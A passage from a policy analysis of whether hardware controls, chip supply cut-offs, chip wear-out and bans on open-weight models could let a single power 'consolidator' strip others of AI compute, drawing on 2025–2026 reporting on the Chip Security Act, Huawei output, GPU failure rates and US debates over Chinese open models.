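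Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia was more confident in private that tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster wants his bill to look practical, but his account fits Nvidia's decision to require a tracking tool less than three weeks later. His account doesn't show that Nvidia could or would build a kill switch.

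Foster now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence, which someone would have to verify before a chip could connect. If the licences had expiry dates, the government could disable chips by refusing to renew their licences.

### Chips that are already in use

The most practical objection is that such controls would come too late for millions of chips. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed self-reports, which Nvidia says work only on its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. The H100 is older than both. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each had the computing power of two and a half H100s, together they would equal only about 1% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

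Supporters can reply that the older chips will soon matter less. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year and all new chips have controls. After four years, the chips without controls would make up only a sixteenth of the total, even if none had failed. This is a good argument for governing frontier training, which uses the newest hardware in huge quantities.

This is less satisfactory for a consolidator, because the older chips would still exist even as their share shrank, and so would the gaming cards and laptops. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism could govern only the frontier of AI. So if a consolidator took power within the next few years, remote controls would probably do little to the independent hardware already in use. They would work better against the big cloud companies, but the consolidator could simply order those companies to turn their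 machines off.

### A switch as a security weakness

A control that can disable thousands of chips is an obvious target for hackers. In February 2022, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the system that managed satellite internet modems for the American company Viasat and used it to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Viasat had to ship almost 30,000 replacements. That system existed for ordinary maintenance, and one designed to turn off AI chips would be at least as tempting a target, especially if hospitals and armies relied on the chips.

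CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies to critics who compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read people's messages. The group points out that location checks don't give anyone access to the data on a chip. Companies would hold the location records and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a reasonable defence of tracking against concerns about hackers and routine surveillance, but it doesn't apply to kill switches. A consolidator could also order the companies to hand over the records.

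Hackers can't send a shutdown command to chips that rely only on expiring licences, because those chips don't accept one. They could still attack the licence issuer. If licences lasted three months and owners' renewals were spread evenly over time, a week-long failure at the issuer would stop about 8% of the chips. If licences lasted one day, it would stop all of them. A ruler who wanted to cut off opponents quickly would prefer short licences, but these would make the whole economy more vulnerable to failures at the issuer. The ruler could reduce that risk by exempting their own chips.

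### Whether buyers would accept the controls

Buyers who don't trust American chips may look for others. After questioning Nvidia about the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Fear of backdoors can't explain all of this, because American export rules blocked many sales and China had its own reasons to promote Huawei. Still, officials would presumably find it easier to argue against an American chip with a confirmed off switch than against one they only suspected of having a backdoor.

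Many countries, though, have no equally good supplier to turn to. Tracking could also make chips easier to buy. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests in its findings that better protection against smuggling could let more countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. A government that must choose between a tracked chip and no chip will probably accept the tracking. It would be much more reluctant to run its ministries on chips that Washington could turn off, but it might have little choice while so few companies can make advanced chips. Ansari thinks this concentration makes hardware controls possible and that the opportunity to use them is narrowing.

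A future consolidator needs the controls to be in chips that people buy years before it takes power, while customers can still object and rivals can still sell alternatives. It would be relying on earlier governments to have introduced the controls for respectable reasons.

### Physical tampering

People who have a chip in their own building can tamper with it for as long as they like, which is a well-known limit on all these mechanisms. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can resist even a hostile state, but building them remains an unsolved engineering problem. Ansari considers absolute protection the wrong goal and recommends hardware that shows clear evidence of tampering. Nuclear inspectors follow a similar principle when they put seals on equipment.

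Evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors can visit and someone can punish the owner, so it suits a treaty between countries that have agreed to inspections. If people hid their chips from a consolidator, it would never see most of the broken seals, and wherever it could send inspectors freely, it could take the hardware instead. Even so, tampering might require rare skills and expensive equipment for every chip, so an underground group might be able to remove the restrictions from a few dozen chips but not from a data centre's worth.

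### Who holds the key

A more basic objection, from people who support diffusion as a check on power, is that whoever controls the licences or updates for most of the world's chips could decide who may use AI. Diffusion is supposed to keep any one actor from having that power. Even if the first controller had good intentions, a later government could inherit the control or a thief could steal it.

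Petrie and colleagues would let control of the rules range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Cryptographers already know how to divide a signing key so that, for example, any three of five holders can produce a valid signature together, and no holder ever has the whole key. The states would publish the design so that everyone could check it.

How much protection this gives depends on what the holders have to agree on. If five countries share the key to an expiring licence and all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can disable the chips by refusing, even though requiring unanimity sounds cautious. If three signatures are enough, three countries must refuse. If one signature is enough, all five must refuse. In general, if *k* of *n* countries must sign a renewal, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block it.

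Letting any one country renew a chip's permission to run would protect owners best, but a single friendly government could then keep smuggled or dangerous chips running. Alternatively, chips could run by default and stop only if several countries signed an order, but owners could avoid the order by disconnecting their chips.

Shared keys would be most useful against one government acting alone. It couldn't disable chips abroad without persuading other key holders, although it could still seize the chips on its own territory. If the United States and China acted together, shared keys would help only if the two still needed another holder's agreement. A country such as India or Brazil would have a strong interest in refusing, since its own companies could lose access. An actor that dominated the world could threaten the other holders until enough complied, or make new chips that recognised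 only its own key.

Designers could also use the same hardware to make access more durable. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could let another state run its model inside sealed chips that would prevent the state from copying or altering the model and the developer from taking it back. They also discuss workloads that a chip would always allow, whatever rules came later. For instance, a chip could always let its owner run small models. This guarantee would have to be built into circuitry that no update could change, and buyers would need a way to confirm that the factory had followed the published design. Most countries don't have laboratories that can check this, so they would have to trust somebody else's inspection.

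## Stopping chip supply and waiting for hardware to wear out

A consolidator could stop people from getting new chips without taking the ones they already have. This would take much less force than searching buildings, because only a few companies make the essential parts of advanced AI chips. But it would be slower, since people could keep using their existing chips. How long it would take to defeat the second premise of the durability argument depends on how quickly those chips fail and how quickly the consolidator's own stock grows.

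### The narrow points in chip production

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but have other companies make them. Nearly all of the world's supply passes through one Taiwanese company, TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC's factories, known as fabs, print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The densest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced processors but produce few of the world's AI chips.

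A consolidator would probably prefer to restrict HBM and advanced packaging, because hardly anyone besides AI chip designers needs them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips took roughly 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2025 and nearly all of the world's HBM. They took only about 11% of TSMC's most advanced wafers, which mostly go into phones, personal computers and other products. A consolidator could therefore cut off the supply of AI chips to its opponents' data centres without causing a shortage of phones. It might not need a ban, because all three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and a large enough buyer can shut out others in such a tight market by ordering everything.

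But gaming cards and laptops, which can run small models, use neither HBM nor this kind of packaging. To stop people from replacing them, the consolidator would have to ration ordinary computers, which would be far more disruptive and unpopular.

### Whether anyone can switch off the fabs

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, which carried the story, ASML gave this assurance when the Dutch government asked about the threat. Zafar notes in *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines* that neither company confirmed the report.

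The report is believable because the machines need continuous maintenance and updates from ASML, as heise online explains in *In case China invades Taiwan*. But nobody has publicly shown what the command would do, how long repairs would take, or whether engineers at the fab could block the command by disconnecting the machines.

ASML may not need a switch, since it could stop sending engineers and parts. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied ever shipping one there. It also pointed out that the machines need ongoing maintenance by its own employees, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. The largest weigh 180 tonnes, so moving one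 secretly would be hard. A country that captured or stole a machine would still have to keep it running without ASML, the only company that knows how.

Withdrawing service would take effect gradually and give the target a strong reason to become self-sufficient. *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* (Schilling, November 2026) raises the possibility that banning ASML from servicing machines in China could help China. This could happen if Chinese firms learned to maintain the machines themselves, or if Chinese fabs started buying from local toolmakers they would otherwise have ignored.

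### How much China could supply

China is the main obstacle to an American cut-off because it has its own chip designers, fabs and memory makers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Those chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce. The Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip, has roughly half the computing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

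Much of this output also depends on foreign parts. American rules cut off China's legal supply of HBM in December 2024, but Chinese firms expected the rules and stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million to Chinese customers in the last month of legal supply. Huawei had also got round earlier controls to obtain over 2.9 million processor dies (the silicon that does the computing) from TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. These stockpiles kept production going for about two years, and Epoch AI expects the HBM to run out in 2026. A cut-off that gives buyers advance warning may therefore have little effect at first.

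Memory is now the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would soon have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year. That may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named its source. Another 750,000 chips use slower memory that China can make itself, and these are still useful for running models, particularly for processing long prompts.

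China's AI chip industry is tiny compared with Nvidia, but if China chose to export its chips, it could replace those that fail in the rest of the world. If the United States and China seized every chip on their own soil, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents would remain elsewhere. If 9% of those failed each year, their owners would need 324,000 H100-equivalents of replacements. Huawei can probably build 990,000 chips without foreign memory, equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s.

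China has few AI chips to spare at the moment. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply can't keep up with demand. Analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90% of China's own market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*), but that market can't get enough chips.

The United States could try to slow Chinese production further. Chinese fabs can't buy EUV machines, but they can buy many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Silicon Canals reports that the MATCH Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would ban those exports too. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might still make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This would be less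 than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but close to the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How often chips fail

A chip can stop being useful because it breaks, because running it no longer makes financial sense, or because its owner can't get the software, parts or power it needs. These happen at very different speeds, and people arguing about how long AI chips last often confuse them.

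The best-known failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports that 148 of these came from faulty chips and 72 from the chips' memory. Together, those 220 faults equal 1.34% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

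This probably overstates how many chips died, because an interruption may need only a restart. Newer figures from Meta are also lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 chips, roughly 32% of them caused by the chips or their memory. If each server held eight chips, that is equivalent to about 3% of chips a year. Some machines also failed repeatedly, and Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong calculations to seven servers. Part of the improvement came from Meta's engineers finding and isolating bad chips quickly, which an underground group might not do as well.

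Training runs last only months, so they provide little evidence about ageing. The longest good record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its chips, of which 4,220 had at least one serious failure. The data cover just over six years, according to *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), so an average of about 4% of the chips failed each year. Failures became more common as the chips aged. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that over 95% of chips in Titan's best-cooled cages survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the coolest positions but only a little over 60% in the warmest. Titan's chips used much less power than current ones, so current chips may not last as long.

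Researchers disagree on which part is most likely to fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) examined two and a half years of errors on an academic system and found memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip. But at Meta, memory was the largest single cause of interruptions. The failure rate evidently depends on the chip model and how its owner runs it.

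Failures also cluster in a small share of machines. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) couldn't predict when a chip would fail, but 64% of future failures occurred in the 5% of machines they had ranked as riskiest. If the overall failure rate were 9% a year and the same machines stayed risky, the other 95% would fail at about 3.4% a year. An average rate may therefore make the typical chip look less durable than it is.

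The claim that AI chips last three years at most has much weaker support. Goedecke traces it to an anonymous Google engineer, whom an anonymous investor quoted on Twitter, apparently from a paid interview. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in the same article that gave the 9% rate, but at that rate three quarters of chips would still work after three years. Goedecke also cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, but their claims are about specific machines, unlike the engineer's guess.

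### When old chips stop being worth running

Investors separately debate how long chips last, because the answer affects reported profits. A company that buys $6 billion of servers spreads the cost over their expected useful life, which comes to $1 billion a year over six years or $2 billion a year over three. Many large operators use five or six years, according to *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) reports that a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years.

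The critics could be right about the accounts even if the chips don't break, because companies may replace chips that still work. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a company with limited electricity may earn more by replacing a working chip than by keeping it. For leading chips since 2017, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. Titan's operators shut it down to make way for a better machine, although it could have kept running.

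The efficiency of newer chips matters little to people who can't buy them. A chip drawing 1,000 watts all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1,300 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A cloud company might scrap an old chip to save that money, but someone with no other access to AI would probably be glad to pay it.

### Drivers, spare parts and power

Loss of support could be a bigger problem for excluded owners than obsolescence. Most AI programs use Nvidia's CUDA software to run on its chips. In 2025 Nvidia dropped support for its Pascal chips, launched in 2016, from new versions of CUDA. Pascal owners can still run their existing models on older versions, but new models may need features those versions lack, and nobody will fix newly discovered security holes. A consolidator that controlled Nvidia could end support much sooner for everyone outside its approved list.

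Servers also need working fans, power supplies, cables and storage. In Meta's recent training run, a firmware fault prevented some storage drives from saving data, which stopped servers whose AI chips still worked. Owners can buy many of these parts from ordinary computer shops, but not the specialised boards that link eight H100s.

Large models are particularly vulnerable to chip failure because they need several chips at once. If each chip has a 9% chance of failing in a year, the chance that all eight in a server survive the year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. The chance that all eight survive seven years is about one in 200. Owners who can trade parts can rebuild complete servers from the surviving chips, and would lose only about half of their servers in that time. People hiding from a consolidator may be afraid to look for trading partners, so a ban on AI could make their servers unusable sooner.

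Someone with a gaming card doesn't have this problem, because one card can run a small model on its own. Goedecke points out that cards used to mine cryptocurrency, often around the clock, are still in use years later. A home computer is also easier to keep powered than a data centre, whose electricity supply a consolidator could cut.

### How fast wear would reduce the stock

A simple formula gives the number of chips left after *t* years without replacements:

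N(t) = N₀(1 − f)ᵗ

Here N₀ is the number at the start and *f* is the share of working chips that fail each year. With *f* at 9%, half remain after about seven years.

| Assumed yearly failure rate | Basis | Time until half remain | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Meta's recent training run | 23 years | 91% | 74% |
| 4% | Titan | 17 years | 88% | 66% |
| 9% | Llama 3 training run | 7 years | 75% | 39% |
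| 20% | A pessimistic guess | 3 years | 51% | 11% |

The formula uses a constant failure rate, so the ten-year figures are probably too high if chips fail more often as they age, as Titan's did. It also counts every fault as permanent, which makes the figures too low. Even so, only a very high failure rate would remove most chips within three years. A consolidator that relied on wear alone would usually wait a decade or more.

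### How fast the owners' share would fall

The consolidator doesn't have to wait that long if its own stock is growing. Suppose dispersed owners hold 10% of the world's compute, get no new chips, and lose 9% of their remaining chips to failure each year. The consolidator holds the other 90% and triples its stock every year, after replacing failed chips. If the world starts with 100 units of compute, after three years the dispersed owners have 10 × 0.91³ = 7.5 units and the consolidator has 90 × 3³ = 2,430. The dispersed owners' share has fallen from 10% to about 0.3%, although three quarters of their chips still work.

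All of these inputs are assumptions. Changing one at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Owners' share after 3 years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| No chips ever fail | 0.4% |
| 20% of the owners' chips fail each year | 0.2% |
| The owners start with 28% | 1.1% |
| The consolidator's stock grows 2.25-fold a year | 0.7% |
| It grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.4% |
| It doesn't grow | 7.7% |

The result depends heavily on the consolidator's growth rate and hardly at all on the failure rate. Tripling each year is a little faster than recent growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the total would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, and that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year because its share would also rise.

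But three years of tripling would be hard to power. If the consolidator started with 90% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, it would finish with 486 million. At 550 watts each, which Dean forecast for 2027, they would need about 267 gigawatts, more than half of America's average electricity use. More efficient chips would reduce that, but growth might well slow before the third year. Even with slower growth, the owners' share would still fall quickly.

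Dilution also requires the consolidator to keep the fabs running for its own benefit. If a war or a shutdown command stopped TSMC completely, nobody would get new chips, both sides' hardware would wear out at about the same rate, and the owners would keep their 10%. Disabling ASML's machines would therefore be a poor way to consolidate power, unless the consolidator could disable other people's fabs but keep its own running.

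Even with a tiny share, the owners in this example would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents left, enough to run 188,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. They could do as much with that hardware as the same amount of compute can do today, but the consolidator would have over 300 times as much. Someone who wants AI for medical advice or for running a newspaper might hardly notice the change, but a group trying to defend its computers against the consolidator's AI probably would.

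### What the excluded owners could do

Owners could make their chips last longer by using them less. Meta's failure rates come from chips under heavy load almost all the time, and Titan's record shows that cooler chips survived better. If wear depended only on hours of use, a chip that ran six hours a day would fail at a quarter of the 9% rate, and half of such chips would last 30 years. The real gain would be smaller, because some parts age even when idle and repeated heating and cooling also causes damage. Owners could also store some chips as spares. Both methods preserve hardware by using it less, so neither slows dilution.

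Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so an old chip could do more each year even as its share of the world's compute fell. But the excluded owners would need someone to keep publishing the more efficient models, and the consolidator could use the same improvements on its much larger stock of chips.

New chips from a rival supplier would make the most difference. Suppose the owners in the first example could buy 4% as much compute each year as the consolidator added, which is roughly Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. After three years they would have almost ten times as much compute as they started with, and 3.9% of the world's total instead of 0.3%. Even buying 1% as much as the consolidator added would leave them with a 1.2% share. A consolidator would therefore have to stop nearly all sales to excluded buyers, who would be willing to pay very high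 prices. Samsung would be an obvious supplier because it makes both advanced processors and HBM, but its legal HBM trade with China largely ended when the United States restricted those sales.

An American consolidator would struggle to stop China from selling chips to its opponents. If the United States and China enforced the cut-off together, buyers would need a new supplier elsewhere, whose factories would take years to build. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production at the end of 2024, even with its own experienced engineers and ASML's cooperation. A consolidator that tripled its compute every year for those four and a half years would end up with about 140 times what it started with.

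## Outlawing models and their distribution

The third premise of the durability argument is that people can use their models despite laws, surveillance and network cuts. Of these, a law is the easiest to create. It needs no special chips or control over cables, and most companies would obey it without anyone searching their computers. Its effect depends on which act it forbids and how many people would have to comply.

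### Six things a law could forbid

A government could make it illegal to train models, publish their weights, host them, use them in a business, possess a copy or use one privately. Hosting here means storing weights for others to download or running a model for customers. The numbers below are rough guesses for the United States, except for the counts of businesses with employees (about 6 million) and households (about 130 million).

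| Forbidden act | Who would have to comply | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|
| Training large models from scratch | AI developers | Dozens |
| Publishing weights | Developers and anyone who releases an altered model | Thousands |
| Hosting | Hubs, model marketplaces and cloud companies | Hundreds |
| Commercial use | Businesses | Up to 6 million |
| Possession | Anyone with a copy | Perhaps millions |
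| Private use | Anyone with a suitable computer | Up to 130 million households |

The number of people a government would have to police grows about a millionfold from training to private use. It falls only at the hosting stage, which makes enforcement easier there. Thousands of people publish altered models, but most rely on Hugging Face or a few similar sites.

Evidence also becomes scarcer further down the table. A large training run needs a data centre, and other people notice when a model is published. A business that uses a banned model has employees who might report it. Someone who runs a small model on an offline laptop may leave no trace outside the room.

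### The American debate over Chinese models

A government that expects to catch few offenders may threaten severe punishment instead. On 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from importing AI technology developed in China. Anyone who deliberately broke the ban could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The ban would probably have covered downloading DeepSeek's weights, so it would have applied to private individuals too. Congress didn't pass the bill. Even a 20-year sentence is a weak deterrent if hardly anyone receives it. If police caught 1% of offenders and courts gave them all the maximum, the average punishment across all offenders would be about ten weeks in prison.

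The Biden administration took a much softer approach to open models that month when it introduced export controls on weights. The controls covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but excluded weights that a developer had published (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). The Commerce Department justified the exclusion by saying that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule.

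The issue returned in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) said the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. American officials had accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the government could impose sanctions on companies that had done so. On 24 July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

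American companies that use or profit from open models pushed back. Microsoft's open letter defending open weights already had more than 230 signatories in July. Some of its supporters accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, as dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* recounts. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, partly credits the industry campaign for the government's apparent decision to leave open models out of its voluntary safety reviews.

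*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the predicted listings hadn't happened by mid-October. They might not have affected users much anyway, because the Entity List limits what Americans can supply to a company but doesn't stop them from using what it publishes. Zhipu (Z.AI) was already on the list when it released a model that a federal standards agency called the most cyber-capable open model yet. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party mentions both the listing and the agency's assessment.

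Congress has concentrated on what the government itself buys. On 1 October two representatives, one from each party, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Agencies would also have to remove any they already have, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes a similar ban for the Defense Department and names ten Chinese companies whose models it would cover.

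Zhou points out that the Senate ban would also cover "derivative models", including those made by adapting, compressing, merging or distilling a banned model. This is a sensible way to stop suppliers from renaming a Chinese model and selling it as their own. But it could be very hard to enforce against distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers needn't contain any of the original's weights.

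On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency also issued a joint advisory accusing six leading Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. By November the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure may have little effect, though. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), expects companies to ignore security whenever a less secure option is cheaper.

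At the start of December 2026, private American companies and individuals could still legally download and run Chinese open models. The disclosure rule was only an idea, the FIREWALL Act was still a bill, and Congress hadn't finished the defence bill. Even a complete ban on Chinese models would have left Americans free to use open models from Meta, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. A consolidator would have to ban all models outside its control, whatever their country of origin, and no American proposal has gone nearly that far.

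### How widely companies use the models

The House committees published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model hub over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, so the committees' three case studies are more informative.

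Airbnb, the short-term rental company, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

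This use is hard to track because downloading a model doesn't require doing business with its developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had never paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures can't show how widely companies use these models. Even the government may not know which models it is using. AsiaOne notes that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

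Still, the three companies knew a good deal about their own use and described it when the committees asked, so the difficulty is mostly in finding out from outside. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would give the government and other buyers much of the missing information. If companies kept such lists for ordinary security reasons, a consolidator could later use them to find most of the businesses that relied on a model it wanted to ban.

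### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. In 2020 Congress created a programme to pay them to remove it, and initially provided $1.9 billion. The estimated cost rose to $4.98 billion, and some carriers delayed the work because they couldn't pay for it. Congress didn't cover the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

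The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that models could be a worse problem than radios on cell towers, because companies can adapt models, rename them and put them into other products without saying where they came from. They are probably right that models are harder to trace, since a radio stays where the carrier put it.

But models should be much easier to replace, because companies wouldn't have to send crews up towers. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A company with several good alternatives could comply with a ban quickly once it knew which models the ban covered. If a consolidator banned all independent models, companies could switch only to models it approved. They could still switch off the banned models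 in an afternoon, although some of their services might stop working.

The Huawei programme was also expensive because Congress wanted rural customers to keep their telephone service and was willing to pay for it. A consolidator might not care enough about the companies it harmed to compensate them.

### What a ban can reach after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that most users depend on and only a few companies control. Publication is the most obvious one, and the main candidates after that are model hubs and cloud companies.

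Export law only partly fits these chokepoints. It is meant to control what foreigners receive, so the government could use it to stop an American hub from sending weights abroad or an American cloud company from running them for a foreign customer. Stopping an American from downloading a Chinese model would generally require a different law, such as a ban on imports or hosting.

MacCarthy argues for concentrating on companies. He opposes banning open models in general but wants to ban those that fail safety tests. The reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers but not criminals. MacCarthy replies that even criminals would have trouble getting and running a large model without a hub or a cloud company, and that American law can reach both. He says a ban would push the models underground, where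 most ordinary people and businesses wouldn't want to go. He compares the ban to gun laws, which he says reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns.

The comparison is imperfect because a person with one gun can't make a million copies of it. But people who want to resist a consolidator can take very little comfort from Peng's objection. A ban that stops only law-abiding users fails if the aim is to catch terrorists, but a consolidator would want to stop those users, because they include newspapers, universities, law firms, opposition parties and rival companies. Most of these organisations have offices, bank accounts and a lot to lose from breaking the law.

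Congress used this method against TikTok in 2024, when it passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. App stores and hosting companies faced penalties of $5,000 for each American user they helped to reach the app, but people faced no penalty for using it. If a similar law covered AI models and 100,000 Americans obtained a banned model from one hub, the hub could owe $500 million. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores when the ban took effect in January 2025, but they restored it the next month after the Trump administration assured them it wouldn't enforce the law. A ban on companies can therefore work very quickly, but only while the government intends to enforce it.

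Such a ban, combined with the withdrawal of closed models, could end most AI use. Closed models account for about 80% of use, according to findings cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and their owners can withdraw them. If nine-tenths of the remaining 20% runs on computers belonging to cloud companies and other hosts, and the consolidator ended that use too, only 2% of the original use would continue. The nine-tenths figure is an assumption, but even if half of open-model use took place on people's own machines, 90% of all use would end.

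Whether this is enough depends on who still uses the models. The consolidator has probably won if they are mostly hobbyists, but a well-organised opposition with its own servers might still limit what the consolidator can do.

### Why a ban might fall short

The clearest limit on a national ban is that other countries can continue to publish and host models. Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when developers worldwide share and adapt open models. Some companies use American restrictions as a selling point. After the June order against hosted Claude models, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. The American military contractor Palantir also recommended open weights to customers who wanted to control their own AI.

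These foreign suppliers matter less to people inside the country with the ban. An American company could download a model from ModelScope in China, but it couldn't legally use it at home if the ban covered commercial use. MacCarthy sees foreign hosts and customers as the main problem with enforcement and wants the United States and China to cooperate on dangerous models, as they already do against child abuse networks. Such an agreement could make the world safer, but the two governments could also use it to suppress independent AI.

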